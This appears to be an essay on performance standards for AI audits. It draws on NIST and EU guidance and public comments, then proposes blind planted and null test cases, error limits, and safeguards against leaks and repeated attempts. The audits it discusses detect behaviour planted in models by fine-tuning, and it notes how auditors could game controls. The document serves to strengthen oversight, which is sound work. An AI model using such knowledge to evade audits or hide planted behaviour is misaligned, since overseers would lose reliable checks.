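*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide for independent evaluators who run existing tests. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guide tells evaluators to check automatic graders against human judgments, use power analysis to choose the number of questions, and keep the questions used to adjust prompts separate from those used for the final result. It does not require negative or positive controls or set a maximum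 error rate.

As a rule of thumb, the guide suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the questions for adjusting the prompts and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. This protects against reporting a prompt that scored well by chance, but it makes the final accuracy estimate less precise. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a final set of 100 gives a 95% interval of about 10 percentage points either way for a model with 50% accuracy, compared with about 4 points for all 500. The split is a small example of a prescribed method, and evaluators who follow it can end up with very different error rates.

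The International Network also describes Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The appendix requires developers to show that their model evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means that a result should be correct under the test conditions, apply to real conditions and hold up when someone repeats the test. Like a performance standard, these requirements concern the quality of the result, but they don't set a maximum error rate, so a developer and a regulator could examine the same evaluation and disagree about whether it complies.

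Two other NIST documents leave the method open without fixing a result. The 2025 *Outline* of a proposed standard for AI testing puts specific methods in an appendix because they are diverse and some are immature. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage process for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. This flexibility is sensible when the methods are changing quickly, but outsiders learn little from a passed assessment if each organisation also chooses what counts as good enough.

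NIST has since turned to studies of uplift, which measure how much access to a model improves people's performance. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from November, NIST invites comments on a draft guide until 22 February. Uplift studies usually include a control group without access to the model, whereas benchmarks and feature searches have no such comparison unless the researcher adds one.

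### What the public comments requested

Hugging Face's *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025) asks NIST for more detailed guidance on validity and reliability, including accepted thresholds and statistical measures such as agreement between annotators.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) is the comment closest to a performance standard. It reports tests of 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. The Princeton researchers point out that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets that depend on the consequences of a failure, and suggest that similar thresholds should inform decisions about deploying AI.

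These targets would limit how often the model fails, but they depend on a standard for screens, which limits how often the test is wrong. The Princeton team found that errors in τ-bench's answer key made agents look overconfident, since an agent could be confident in a correct answer and still be marked wrong. When the team used only tasks without known grading errors, nearly all the agents' predictability scores improved. A reliability threshold applied to the original benchmark would have failed some agents because of grading errors.

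The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations want stricter rules for areas such as housing, lending and criminal justice. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes a test of whether language models steer homebuyers by race. Manual audits of the raw data found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. The letter therefore recommends adding human review and field tests to automated benchmarks in these areas, but it does not propose a numerical error rate.

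### A performance standard for AI screens

None of this guidance is a performance standard for AI screens, but the four precedents contain the parts needed for one. The version below combines those parts, and none of the organisations above has proposed it.

| Element | Requirement | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Stated claim | The auditor names the property, the kind of model and what counts as one error | Separate error rates for peptides and proteins |
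| Frozen procedure | Software, prompts, judge model, threshold and number of attempts stay the same | Validation of an assay before use under M10 |
| Blind cases | A third party supplies planted and null cases and withholds the answers until the auditor has given every verdict | Entrapment sequences |
| Error limits | The results show, with 95% confidence, a false positive rate below one limit and a detection rate above another | The genome-wide threshold and the 1% rate in proteomics |
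| Continued checks | Known cases go into later batches, and a second method re-examines some real cases | Control samples and repeat measurements under M10 |

The null cases matter as much as the limits. If they were all copies of one unmodified model, an auditor could pass by flagging any fine-tuned model. The third party should therefore include models fine-tuned on ordinary data, for about as long and in about the same style as the planted models. It also has to decide in advance how to label benign models whose safeguards have weakened by accident.

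Freezing the procedure is difficult when another company owns part of it. NFHA warns that a provider may withdraw the model that acts as judge, which breaks the evaluation. An auditor who replaces the judge has a new procedure with an unknown error rate, and should repeat the testing. M10 likewise requires at least a partial validation after a significant change to an assay.

NIST already runs a programme that could be a template for holding the test cases. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that outside experts can submit new datasets, and that NIST tests models on them in a closed environment so that developers cannot train on the data. The programme began in July 2026 with models that process both images and text. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* adds that participation is voluntary and that NIST has cautioned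 against reading too much into the early results. The programme measures model performance using questions with known answers. To certify an audit, NIST would need to hold models whose properties are already known.

### A worked example

Suppose a standard covers audits for behaviour planted in a model by fine-tuning. It requires a false positive rate below 5% and a detection rate above 80%, each with 95% confidence. A third party prepares 200 clean models and 100 with planted behaviour, mixes them and asks the auditor for one verdict on each.

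An auditor with a true false positive rate of 5% would raise ten false alarms on average, but might raise fewer by luck. The chance of four or fewer is 2.6%, and of five or fewer is 6.2%, so the standard allows at most four. By the same reasoning, the auditor must detect at least 87 of the planted models. The table gives the 95% confidence bounds in brackets.

| Audit | False alarms in 200 clean models | Detections in 100 planted models | Verdict |
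|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 (at most 3.8%) | 91 (at least 85%) | Pass |
| B | 8 (at most 7.1%) | 97 (at least 92%) | Fail |
| C | 0 (at most 1.5%) | 70 (at least 62%) | Fail |

Audit B fails although its observed false positive rate was 4%, because 200 models are too few to show that a rate so close to the limit is below it. This protects the audit's users but fails many auditors who only just meet the standard. An audit with a true false positive rate of 3% would raise too many false alarms to pass in 72% of attempts. One with a true rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90% would pass both parts about 83% of the time. More test cases would reduce these wrongful failures.

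The fine-tuning audit by Egler and colleagues would fall well short of the required 80% detection rate. Existing audits may be unable to meet that rate, in which case the authority could start with a lower one and raise it as the tools improve.

An audit can also pass when most of its alarms are false. If 1 in 100 models has a planted behaviour, an audit exactly at the two limits would flag 80 planted models and 495 clean ones in every 10,000, so only 14% of its alarms would be correct. To make half of them correct at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.8%. Demonstrating that rate requires testing about 370 clean models without a false alarm. The authority therefore needs to estimate how common the behaviour is before it sets the limits, and it needs a plan for following up alarms.

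### Leaks and repeated attempts

Controls lose their value when auditors know them. An auditor who has seen the planted models can tune a tool to recognise them, perhaps from a trace of the training process that natural cases lack. The NFHA letter notes that evaluation frameworks often become targets for optimisation, and benchmark developers share this concern. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with NIST's AI centre. Scale's Max Fenkell said that models overfit to widely distributed tests, and that the company had held the data out so that people could trust the results.

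Secrecy alone is not enough, because an auditor can learn from the verdicts or keep trying until it passes. In the worked example, an audit with a true false positive rate of 5% has a 2.6% chance of meeting the limit by luck. If it detects enough planted models every time, it has a 41% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts on fresh cases. The third party should count the attempts and publish the number, as Singh and colleagues recommended for private variants on Chatbot Arena. It can also require a second pass on new cases, since the audit has only a 0.07% chance of meeting the limit by luck twice in a row.

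Keeping the cases secret prevents outsiders from reading the questions and answer keys, which is how they found many of the errors in public benchmarks. The third party could publish each set after retiring it, so that others can look for mislabelled cases and challenge old verdicts. It would then have to keep making new sets. Artificial features take little work to make, but models take much more because each one needs its own training and a check that it learned the planted behaviour.

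### One limit for every claim

A list of features for further study and a decision to withdraw a model need different error rates. Limits also vary in the precedents. M10 allows a deviation of 15% for chromatography and 20% for assays that rely on binding to an antibody or similar molecule, and geneticists use stricter thresholds when they test more variants.

A standard for AI could likewise specify how to demonstrate an error rate and set different limits for different uses. The people who rely on the result, or a regulator, should set the limits, because an auditor could choose lenient ones. The stricter tier that NFHA and the other organisations want for housing and lending is one example of this approach.

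AI auditors cannot yet demonstrate error rates as low as those expected in aviation, though. Regulators expect an aircraft system to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating a false positive rate that low would take about three billion clean control cases. Aircraft engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of separate components and check that the failures are independent. Nobody yet understands AI audits well enough to do the same, so a standard can only set rates that auditors can demonstrate with a few hundred or a few thousand cases.

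### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

In safety work, missing a dangerous model may be far worse than investigating a harmless one. The International Network's guide makes a related point about hiring software, where one employer may want to avoid missing strong candidates while another may want to filter out weak ones. Some people would conclude that safety audits shouldn't have to limit false positives at all.

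The costs can instead determine the limit. A more lenient threshold is worthwhile if

extra harmful models found × cost of missing one > extra false alarms × cost of one false alarm.

The audit by Egler and colleagues detected 6.2% of harmful cases with no false positives, 56.2% at a false positive rate of 1%, and 60.1% at 5%. The table shows how many times worse than a false alarm a missed model must be to justify each increase in the false positive rate.

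| Models that are harmful | From 0% to 1% false positives | From 1% to 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.2 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 102 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 1,025 |

If a false alarm takes a day of an expert's time and 1 in 100 models is harmful, raising the false positive rate from 0% to 1% is worthwhile when preventing a miss is worth more than two days of that time. Raising it from 1% to 5% is worthwhile only when preventing a miss is worth more than 102 days. That may well be justified for a model that could help someone cause a disaster, but probably not for one that flatters its users. The rates are uncertain because the study covered so few models.

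This calculation assumes that experts investigate every alarm. Suppose instead that 100 of 10,000 models are harmful, and the experts have time to investigate only 100 alarms, chosen at random. At a false positive rate of 1%, they would find about 36 harmful models. At 5%, they would find about 11, because the extra false alarms would take up most of their time. Tolerating more false positives can therefore increase the number of harmful models that get through.

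Even at 5%, this audit misses 40 of every 100 harmful models, so changing the threshold isn't enough where a miss would be catastrophic. The developer needs a better audit, or safeguards that work even if the audit finds nothing.

### Room for exploration

Requiring a known error rate at the start of a search could discourage researchers from trying new methods. They can't prepare control cases for a property that nobody has thought of yet, and the first version of a useful tool may perform badly. Early sparse autoencoders, for example, would probably have failed any serious standard.

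In genetics, researchers have to meet the significance threshold only when they call a variant established. They can still examine variants with weaker p-values, publish them as suggestive and follow them up in new samples. A similar rule for interpretability would let a team publish any list of features as candidates. The team would need to meet the standard only when it claims that a feature detects deception, or when a developer cites the feature as evidence that a model is safe.

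The distinction works only if readers and later researchers respect it. Each of the 18 depression genes began as a reasonable hypothesis and was studied at least ten times before Border and colleagues tested them all in large samples. Journals can help by requiring the label "candidate" in the title or abstract, where people who never read the methods will see it. A strict standard for claims will still delay some true findings, as it did for depression. This will affect small research groups most, because they cannot easily assemble hundreds of control cases. Groups could divide that work by building a shared set of cases, much as geneticists share their samples.
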